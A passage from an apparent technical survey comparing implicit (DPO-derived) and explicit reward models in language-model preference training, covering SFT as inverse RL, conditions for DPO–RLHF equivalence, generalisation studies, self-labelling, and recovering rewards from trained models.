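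Σ_t [ Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_(t+1)) ] − V(s_0).

The sum is the total reward of the example, and V(s_0) is the highest expected total reward any policy could achieve from the prompt, including the entropy bonus. Pairing each V(s_t) with the Q-value at the same position turns the expression into Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t), the log-probability that SFT maximises. The proof requires undiscounted rewards with no extra penalty on their size.

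The identity also shows how SFT avoids estimating Z(x). Here V(s_0) is log Z(x), and the softmax computes the normalising sum at each position by adding over the vocabulary, which is manageable. Z(x) has to be estimated when the reward is a separate network, but not when the reward comes from the policy's own probabilities.

Li, Vu and colleagues then used the extracted rewards for further training. They fine-tuned four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 example responses and applied reinforcement learning to the same prompts. The reward for each token was

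log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s),

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the SFT models in 55–67% of comparisons across three sets of prompts.

This formula is an implicit reward with β equal to 1 and the halfway copy as the reference policy. It measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning pushes the model further in the same direction. The equivalence proof concerns a different quantity, log π_SFT on its own. When Li, Vu and colleagues used log π_SFT as the reward, the models won only 40–51% of comparisons, so they were usually worse than before. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so a reward that sums log-probabilities favours short responses. Subtracting the reference removes much of this bias.

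In another of their tests, on shaping, a reward that kept the value terms won 2 to 9 percentage points less often than one without them. The two have the same optimal policy in theory, but the value terms made the rewards noisier and harder to learn from. Equivalent rewards can therefore lead to different policies when training stops short of the optimum.

Li, Xu and colleagues claim more broadly that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. Their reward for a complete response equals its log-probability, multiplied by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. For a given prompt, this reward therefore ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2% with this method, while the best of four trained reward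 models in the comparison scored 70.1%. The claim is about next-token prediction, but this model had also been instruction-tuned, which may have contributed to its score.

They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own extracted reward, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. With only a small penalty for drift, this reward pushes the model towards its single most likely response, so the training may have helped mainly by making the model more consistent. In their printed example, the original model lapsed into nonsense and Python code partway through its answer, and the trained model did not. They compared the trained model only with the original, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from consistency and how much from better judgement. They acknowledge that the method could amplify a model's existing biases.

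Wulfmeier and colleagues treat SFT as the simplest member of a family of IRL methods. They rewrite IQ-Learn as the SFT loss plus a penalty that ties each token's probability to the change in value that the token causes. Without the penalty, the method is ordinary SFT. In experiments with T5 and PaLM 2 models, the penalty improved task performance slightly and increased the variety of responses by more. It also reduced overfitting on small datasets.

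They then checked whether the extracted rewards tracked the quality of generated responses on summarisation, translation and mathematics. With the penalty and some of the model's own responses in the training data, the rank correlations with standard measures of quality ranged from 0.17 to 0.65. For ordinary SFT they were between −0.05 and 0.04, which is effectively zero. This seems to conflict with the RM-Bench result, but RM-Bench compares responses to the same prompt, while these correlations cover whole validation sets. The rewards for each prompt include an arbitrary constant, which may hide any information in the SFT rewards when responses are ranked across prompts.

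### Does the demonstrator fit the model?

SFT and IQ-Learn have equivalent objectives, but this does not establish that the extracted reward is the one that guided the people who wrote the examples. That conclusion also requires assuming that their chance of writing a response grows exponentially with its reward. The theorems in *Generalist Reward Models* depend on this assumption, and Li, Xu and colleagues concede that even complete knowledge of the writers' behaviour would not recover the true reward.

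They prove instead that the extracted reward predicts nearly the right preferences if the model's probabilities are close enough to the writers'. The bound on the prediction error grows with the length of the response. For 1,000 tokens, with their scaling constant set to 1, the bound is informative only if the model's and the writers' log-probabilities differ by less than 0.002 at every possible token. Li, Vu and colleagues separately show that a small error in the policy means a small error in the reward. This result requires a strong penalty on rewards in the IRL objective, whereas their equivalence with SFT requires no penalty on rewards at all.

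The assumption treats common responses as good ones, which is doubtful for much of the text that language models learn from. Jacob Zuma was president of South Africa from 2009 to 2018. If a model trained mostly on text from those years were asked who the president is, it would give his name a high probability and therefore a high reward, although the writers of that text were not expressing a preference for an outdated answer. Internet text also comes from many authors with different aims, so a single reward may not explain how often each kind of sentence appears. Carefully selected examples from a few trained writers fit the assumption better.

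Demonstrations alone cannot test the assumption if the reward can take any form. Cao and colleagues proved that every policy that gives each action some probability is optimal for some reward, so no writing habits could contradict the assumption. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the reward to 22 weights, which were the same for every destination, so their model could have failed to predict new trips.

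Comparisons can test whether the Bradley–Terry model fits labelers' preferences even without such restrictions. If 73% of labelers prefer B to A and 73% prefer C to B, the model implies that 88% prefer C to A. If the true figure were 60%, no rewards for the three responses could fit all three percentages, and both an explicit reward model and DPO would get at least one of them wrong.

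## When do the implicit and explicit rewards coincide?

DPO and RLHF are equivalent in theory but often produce different policies in practice. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that both reach the optimal policy under ideal conditions. The implicit reward then equals the explicit one, apart from a constant for each prompt. If labelers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the equivalence requires that:

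- the policy network can express the optimal policy, and the reward network can express the labelers' reward
- the reference policy gives every relevant response some probability
- the comparisons cover the responses that the trained policy could produce, with enough labels to estimate people's preferences
- training reaches the exact optimum.

### Networks that cannot express the optimum

DPO's derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so raising one response's probability also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the implicit reward that best fits the compared pairs, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

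Their example has three responses with the same rewards as A, B and C (0, 1 and 2), and a reference policy that makes all three equally likely. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ), so it cannot make B more likely without making C less likely. Suppose β is 10 and nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. DPO sets θ to about 0.1 to reproduce B's one-point lead over A. This lowers the probability of C, the best response, from 33% to 30%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with a correct reward model would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average to 1.02. Even unlimited labels would not help DPO if the mix of comparisons stayed the same. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to make up for what the policy cannot express. It matched held-out human preferences better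 than DPO did.

Shi and colleagues worked out which method does better when one or both networks are too limited, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward network can express the true reward | Reward network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can express the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may not |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO may not | Either can do better |

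When neither network can express the true reward but both can express exactly the same set of rewards, the two methods perform equally well. The implicit and explicit rewards can therefore agree even though both are wrong.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, using a harmlessness classifier as the true reward and an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, RLHF with the true reward did better than DPO. When they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last block and final layer, DPO did better.

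They also argue that a policy is more likely to fall short than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score complete responses, while a policy has to reflect future reward at every token. In the example of the South African president, a reward model can give the whole reward at "Ramaphosa", but the policy must already favour "Cyril".

This can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analysed two-token responses whose reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, an explicit reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, but DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d / n. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, ignoring constants, DPO's squared error is about 14 times as large. The faster rate requires an estimator that takes a lot of computation. One that takes less has a weaker guarantee, which is worse than DPO's on very large datasets.

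### Responses that nobody compared

Suppose that labelers compare only A and B, with β at 1 and the earlier reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Unlimited labels would establish that B is one point better than A. Many policies have this margin, including these three:

| Policy | A | B | C | Margin of B over A | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 1 | 0.84 |
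| Most probability on C | 0.0315 | 0.0685 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| C almost unchanged | 0.285 | 0.621 | 0.094 | 1 | 0.70 |

All three therefore have the same DPO loss. The policy that gives C 90% probability scores below the reference policy, which scores 0.6 without training. If C's true reward were −5 instead of 2, the 90% policy would score −6.2, but the comparisons would not change.

The policy DPO finds depends on the network and the training algorithm. If each response had its own logit, gradient descent would raise B's logit and lower A's by the same amount, which would give the last policy in the table. In a language model the responses share parameters, so training on A and B can raise or lower C's probability.

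An explicit reward model has no comparisons with C either, so it has to score C from C's features. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two features describe three responses, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If these are A, B and C, any linear score that puts B one point above A must also put C one point above B, which happens to be correct. DPO makes the same inference if its policy uses the same features. If C were a bad response, both methods would be wrong.

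RLHF has some protection that DPO lacks, because it applies the KL penalty to responses that the policy generates during training. In the example, RLHF would give C a probability of 90% only if the reward model scored C about 5 points above A. If developers capped the scores at 2, C would get at most 32%. DPO computes its loss only on the responses in the dataset, so the loss does not reflect any shift of probability to C.

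Song and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference. They assumed that DPO's implicit reward was accurate, up to a small error, on responses from the reference policy. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives one of three responses a probability of zero. With a small error on the other two, the DPO policy gives that response some probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the objective minus infinity. With a reward model whose scores stay between −R and R, RLHF keeps the divergence below 2R/β.

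Language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, but a tiny probability causes a similar problem. If the reference gave C a probability of one in a billion, a policy that gave it 90% would have a KL divergence of about 18 from the reference. Song and colleagues proved that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to the largest density ratio that any policy could have. Their bound for RLHF depends only on policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, although even these can have very large density ratios.

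They then added to DPO a KL penalty on the policy's own responses and called the result HyPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%, which was still lower than PPO's.

RLHF can also fail when the data leave out some responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference policy produces an adequate response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. In one version, it also produces each of two rare responses 5% of the time. One of these has a reward of 1, and the other has a reward of 0, like all the remaining responses. Ten comparisons have a 12% chance of including neither rare response, and in that case a reward model that swaps their scores fits the data as well as the correct one.

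If developers learn the wrong reward model and set β to 0.1, the optimal policy assigns 94% probability to the rare, worthless response. This policy's average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy. DPO and RLHF both reach this policy if they learn the same wrong reward, so the implicit and explicit rewards coincide but are both wrong.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the density ratio, log z, with z + log z. This penalises large density ratios much more strongly. With the same wrong reward and β, the worthless response gets 26% of the probability and the average true reward is 0.36. Huang and colleagues proved that χPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well, while DPO's guarantee requires good coverage of every policy it might choose.

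*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already proved a guarantee of this kind, but Song and colleagues consider its algorithm too hard to scale to language models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a dataset fixed in advance rarely provides enough coverage for the most capable models.

The coverage condition in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) is only that a reward that is accurate on the dataset is also reasonably accurate on the optimal policy's responses. Shared features can make this true even when some responses are missing from the data, as in the example where comparisons of A and B were enough to score C. Developers cannot easily check the condition, because they don't have the optimal policy.

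### Too few labels and early stopping

Many datasets contain only one label for each pair, so the preferred response wins 100% of its recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 100% preference requires an infinite margin, so the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that the policies DPO approaches in this case do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β.

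The scores of an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs can also grow without limit. But RLHF optimises the policy in a separate step, so the reference policy still affects the result as long as the scores are finite.

In practice, DPO policies stay near the reference partly because developers stop training early. Agarwal and colleagues treat early stopping as a limit on which policies training can reach. The size of the implicit reward then depends on both training length and people's preferences. They also found that a squared loss, which aims for a fixed margin, worked better than DPO's logistic loss on a summarisation task.

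### Is the shared optimum the right target?

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence depends on a hidden assumption that RLHF's optimal policy makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. Because the optimal policy rescales the reference probabilities, it can favour the rejected response if the reference strongly does. In the example, labelers prefer C to B, but the optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.467 and C 0.318.

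Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives in such cases, but this conflicts with the result of Shi and colleagues, which the algebra supports. A DPO policy that exactly fits the preferences among A, B and C also gives B a probability of 0.467 and C a probability of 0.318. The two methods are equivalent with or without the assumption, which determines whether their shared optimum ranks responses as people do.

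Yang and colleagues are still right that, in practice, DPO's loss can fall while the policy continues to favour the rejected response, and that the updates weaken as the margin grows. Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a constraint that pushes the policy to make the preferred response more likely. In the example, setting β below 0.72 would also make C more likely than B.

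Hu and colleagues object that DPO can worsen a reference policy that is already good. They define the ideal policy as one whose probabilities match people's preferences. If 75% of people prefer the first of two responses, the ideal policy gives that response a probability of 75%. Suppose the reference already does so. To predict the 75% preference, DPO fits a reward margin of log 3. With β at 1, this triples the odds from 3:1 to 9:1, and the first response's probability rises to 90%. Hu and colleagues proved that DPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference is poor without moving it away from the ideal where the reference is good.

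As β falls, the policy moves from the reference towards always giving the most popular response, so in general no value of β makes it match people's preferences. RLHF's optimum behaves the same way, since both methods multiply the reference odds by e^(reward difference/β). This mismatch is therefore an objection to the target that the two methods share.

Their remedy, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), drops the implicit reward. One version trains the policy's own odds to match people's preferences and adds a separate penalty for drifting from the reference. Another aims for a weighted average of people's preferences and those implied by the reference. If people and the reference both favor one response over another 75% of the time, either version leaves the policy at 75%. In a test with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a very weak penalty, EXPO recovered all three, while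 DPO put all the probability on the most popular response. EXPO also had higher win rates than DPO on two real datasets, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Whether a policy should match people's preferences depends on why they disagree. Matching makes sense when they differ in taste, but not when some of them are wrong about a fact. If a quarter of labelers wrongly choose Jacob Zuma as the current president of South Africa, a policy that names him a quarter of the time is worse than one that never does.

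### Does an RLHF policy carry its reward model's scores?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning also has an implicit reward, but that reward matches the explicit reward model only if training reaches the optimum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) restates the result that a policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. A small shortfall can still leave large errors in the implicit reward.

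Suppose that training in the original example stops at probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20 for A, B and C. This policy scores 0.78 on the objective, close to the maximum of 0.84. Its implicit rewards are −0.36, 0.12 and 0.69, so the gaps from A to B and from B to C are about 0.5 and 0.6, whereas both gaps are 1 in the reward model's scores.

Errors can be larger for rare responses. If the reference gives a fourth response a probability of one in a million and the reward model scores it 5, the policy will probably never generate it during reinforcement learning. Its implicit reward can then stay near 0, although it would be about 4.2 at the optimum. This error lowers the objective by less than 0.0001, so it would not be visible in the training curve.

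Some developers also train without the KL penalty that defines the implicit reward. Most of the reinforcement learning runs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) omitted it. In the runs that included it, the penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping early. Without the penalty, training gives no value of β for the implicit reward formula, and the policy's log density ratios need not be proportional to the reward model's scores.

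For AI agents, the implicit and explicit rewards may differ even when the policy is optimised exactly. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that when an action's outcome is random, the value terms no longer cancel over a sequence of steps. Suppose an agent's only option is to run a web search, which succeeds half the time for a reward of 2 and otherwise earns 0. The policy is optimal, but it and the reference both choose the search with certainty, so the implicit reward is 0 whether the search succeeds or fails.

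## Which kind of reward model judges new responses better?

When developers train both kinds of reward model on the same comparisons, the explicit model usually ranks new responses more accurately, though researchers disagree about why. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so guessing scores 50% on average.

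### The first systematic comparison

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each experiment, they trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds performed about equally well, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. Across all tests under distribution shift, the implicit models were less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

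The other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested the two changes separately with Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, but had Llama 3 8B models write new responses and GPT-4 judge them. The implicit model did worse than the explicit one in both cases. The change in responses matters more for preference training, because a policy's responses change as it learns.

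### Hidden representations and tokens

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause by asking how one training step on one comparison changes the reward of some other response. To keep the mathematics manageable, they held the hidden representations fixed and trained only the final layer. For an explicit reward model, the reward of a new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes by

η g · ⟨ h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ⟩.

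Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and h is the hidden representation of a prompt and response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The words of the new response affect its reward only through h. Hidden representations tend to encode meaning, so when the preferred response gains reward, a paraphrase of it should too.

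For an implicit reward model, the formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. It multiplies each comparison by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a new token a and a training token b, the coefficient is

1[a = b] − π(a | context of b) − π(b | context of a) + Σ_v π(v | context of a) π(v | context of b),

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The coefficient is positive for identical tokens. For different tokens it can be negative, and it is likely to be negative when each would have been a plausible choice in the other's place. Synonyms often fit that description. Raising the reward of a response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

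Suppose a prompt has four one-word answers, and training includes a single comparison in which "yes" is preferred to "no". A training step raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. In the explicit model, suppose the hidden representations are (1, 0) for "yes", (−1, 0) for "no", (0.9, 0.3) for "certainly" and (−0.8, 0.5) for "never", and that training gives the linear head the weights (0.5, 0). With β at 1, the rewards are:

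| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 78.4% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| no | 20% | 4.2% | −1.55 | −0.50 |
| certainly | 20% | 11.5% | −0.55 | 0.45 |
| never | 10% | 5.8% | −0.55 | −0.40 |

The explicit model ranks "certainly" above "never", although neither word appeared in training. The implicit model scores them equally. It also gives "certainly" a negative reward, because raising the probability of "yes" lowered the probability of "certainly".

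Razin and colleagues proved that this tie always occurs when responses are one token long, the hidden representations are fixed, and neither token of the test pair appeared as a response in training. The implicit model then stays at 50% accuracy however long training lasts. Each token has its own row of weights in the final layer, and training doesn't change the rows of unseen tokens. Their rewards change only through the normalising sum, which shifts both by the same amount.

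The explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly if the max-margin separator does. This separator is the linear head that divides preferred from rejected training responses by the widest possible gap. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the quality of the hidden representations. If the representation of "certainly" were close to that of "no", the explicit model would fail as well.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

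Real training changes the hidden representations, and real responses have many tokens, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with every parameter trainable and with multi-token responses. They took prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts to prefer agreement, starting from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

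Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even for 40 new prompts. The researchers then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%.

A score of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models ranked the paraphrases backwards. The choice of words may be partly responsible. Both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My". In the training data, two of the four disagreeing responses also begin with "My", but none of the agreeing ones do. A model that has learned to make "My" a less likely opening would give the agreeing paraphrases lower scores. It would still be relying on particular tokens, as the theory predicts. But there were only two paraphrases on each side, so other wordings might have produced a smaller reversal.

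The larger study used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one setting, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They call this a token-level shift because the tokens change but the meaning doesn't. They also tested the same reward models on mathematics and code, as a domain shift. In the other setting, they trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematics problems. They used a second set of mathematics problems for the token-level shift, and general chat and code for the domain shift.

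| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse under both token-level shifts. Under domain shift, they were about 10 points more accurate on mathematics and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this advantage to future work. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model were close to guessing on chat and code, so their similar scores show only that neither had learned anything useful there.

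This advantage does not contradict the earlier study, because Lin and colleagues focused on chat, instruction following and summaries. The results on familiar data are harder to reconcile, because Razin and colleagues found a gap of about 10 points on UltraFeedback, while Lin and colleagues found the two kinds about equal across their datasets. Razin and colleagues attribute their gap to wording, since unseen responses from the same dataset are similar in meaning to the training responses but use different tokens. The two studies also used different base models and training settings.

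Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations. The gap remained when the researchers removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on the hidden representations of every token instead of only the last. They also tested a reward model whose score is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. Like an implicit reward model, it keeps the original final layer, but it was about as robust to rewording as the explicit models. The implicit models' weakness therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

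Released reward models show a similar gap. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit model of similar size, scored 70.0%. The two models had different training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the type of reward alone.

### Is generating harder than judging?

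Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. An implicit reward model uses the same probabilities for both, so the difficulty of writing good answers might make it a worse judge.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They trained reward models from the same starting model on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. The explicit model was the most accurate on unseen comparisons. A model that scored a summary by its log-probability alone came second, and the DPO model, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, came last. The order was the same when they used each reward model to pick the best of many generated summaries.

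Swamy and colleagues propose that a fairly simple rule can separate good summaries from bad ones, while the policy that writes good summaries is more complex. If networks need less data to learn simpler functions, RLHF has an advantage, because it uses the comparisons only to learn the rule, while DPO has to learn the whole policy from them. In support, they found that an explicit reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

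They could also test this explanation. In their ordinary experiments, they took a DPO policy, had an explicit reward model rank 25 new summaries for each prompt, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. The policy improved, although the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the policy. If it improved because judging is easier than writing, the improvement should disappear where judging is just as hard.

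They tried two such tasks. In the first, summaries were only two words long, which makes writing them much simpler, and the extra round of training raised the win rate by about 1% at most. In the second, the extra round brought no improvement. The reward there was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To judge by this standard, a reward model would need the person's summary, and a policy that had it could copy it.

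*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at a 2025 workshop, also concludes that generating good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad. It reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective. It partly attributes the problem to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, which make learning inefficient, and reports better implicit rewards after removing the log-softmax step. This improvement also fits Razin and colleagues' account. Without the softmax, "certainly" would no longer lose reward when "yes" gains it, although it would still gain none if representations were fixed.

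Razin and colleagues reply that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate good ones. If every correct response has a reward of δ and every incorrect one has a reward of 0, the optimal policy's implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one. But the total probability of correct responses is at most e^(δ/β) times their probability under the reference policy. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference policy wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy would write one at most about seven times in a billion.

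The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large network. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each paired with a correct and an incorrect route. On 200 new networks, the implicit model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time and the explicit model 98.0%. The implicit model wrote no correct routes when prompted to generate them, even for the networks it had trained on.

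This refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must be able to generate correct answers before it can recognise them. The difficulty of generating may still matter in learning from human preferences, though. The proof shows that a policy with accurate implicit rewards exists, but Swamy and colleagues' argument is about how much data training needs to find one. The task may also suit implicit rewards unusually well. One can check a route step by step, by looking for a link between each point and the next, and an implicit reward is a sum over such steps. The quality of a summary is harder to divide into steps.

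The two sides also measure different things. The tests with two-word summaries and ROUGE-L compared trained policies, and the reported results don't show whether the accuracy gap between the reward models closed. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may help explain why RLHF policies often outperform DPO policies, but they reject it as the reason implicit reward models rank responses less accurately. Their own explanation for the lower accuracy has better support, because it predicts which changes to the responses will reduce accuracy.

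### Labelling new training data

Developers could use a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to label its own responses, and so continue training without new human judgements. Chen, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), with a method called DICE. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses from a DPO-trained model. They labelled the response with the highest implicit reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then ran DPO on these pairs, with the current policy as the new reference, and repeated the process.

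The implicit reward favoured long answers. In the first round, the preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character and set its size to bring the average length difference close to zero. They also mixed in some of the original preference data to limit the damage from wrong labels.

After two rounds, the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.7% to 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 18.2% to 27.6%. Most of the gain depended on the length penalty. Zephyr reached only 13.3% after one round without the penalty or the original data, but 18.9% with only the penalty added. The researchers saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

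Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with an explicit model trained on the same data. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. This is the opposite of what Lin and Razin found, but the test may have favoured the implicit reward. The pairs came from the DICE training data, where each pair consists of the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward, adjusted for length, out of 16. The test therefore included only pairs with a large difference in implicit reward.

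Later comparisons favoured explicit reward models. Swamy and colleagues found that a DPO model could improve its results by choosing among its own samples, but that an explicit reward model ranked those samples better. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B with new prompts, using each kind of reward model to label the responses. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit model's.

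Implicit rewards can also help select existing data, where an error in the reward does not produce a wrong label. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the original labels and used a DPO-trained model to find the pairs with the smallest margins, which influence DPO's updates the most. Training on the selected 10% of the data beat training on all of it in more than 67.5% of cases. This rule ranks pairs with a negative margin first, so it can also select pairs that people labelled wrongly.

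In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used implicit rewards to judge the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Their training labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct. Like comparisons of whole responses, such labels do not determine how the reward is divided among the steps, and the step scores can reflect formatting. Gao and colleagues instead trained the log density ratio, averaged over the tokens so far, to predict after each token whether the solution would reach the correct answer.

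With Qwen3-0.6B, this raised the reward model's score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors in solutions, from 27.8 with DPO training to 39.1. Reinforcement learning with the new rewards also produced a better policy, whose average score rose from 14.0 to 16.3. The improved model still computes rewards from a log density ratio, so at least part of the weakness came from how the earlier models were trained.

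## Can the reward behind a trained model be recovered from its behaviour?

An auditor may want to know what reward shaped a language model but lack the reward model and the training records. If the auditor can read the probabilities that the trained model and the model it started from assign to a response, the log of their ratio gives an implicit reward for that response. If the auditor can only collect responses from the two models, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can fit a reward that explains how they differ. Both approaches can produce a reward that predicts how training changed the model's behaviour, but it is much harder to show that the model itself optimises for that reward.

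### Reading the reward from probabilities

The log ratio needs no fitting, but it gives the reward for which the trained policy is optimal, which may differ from the reward the developers used. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (*PoEM*, 2026) trained 20 copies of the small model Qwen3-0.6B, each on a different reward calculated from the text, such as formality or variety of vocabulary. They scored the same responses with the 20 rewards and the 20 log ratios. The log ratios varied along about half as many independent directions as the rewards. Different rewards can therefore change a policy in similar ways, which makes it hard to tell from the policy which reward the developers used.

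A log ratio gives a response a score, but someone still has to work out which property of the response produced it. Christian and colleagues checked whether their modified log ratio could reveal a change they had made themselves. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to favour ten words associated with authority, then tested which of several scores best picked out those words. The log ratio weighted by probability did best. Single words are an easy case because researchers can score the whole vocabulary, but they can't list every possible paragraph.

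An implicit reward may reflect something that has little to do with human preferences. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) detects machine-written text using the log ratio of the probabilities that an instruction-tuned model and its base model assign to it. A higher ratio means that a language model is more likely to have written the text, so a high implicit reward may mean only that a response reads like a chatbot's.

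### Contrastive IRL

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover a reward from responses alone. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with K responses from the baseline, the model before preference training. A separate network, the scorer, gives each response a score R and learns to pick out the one from the trained model. Its predicted probability for response i is

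e^(R(x, y_i)) / Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j)),

where the sum runs over all K + 1 responses.

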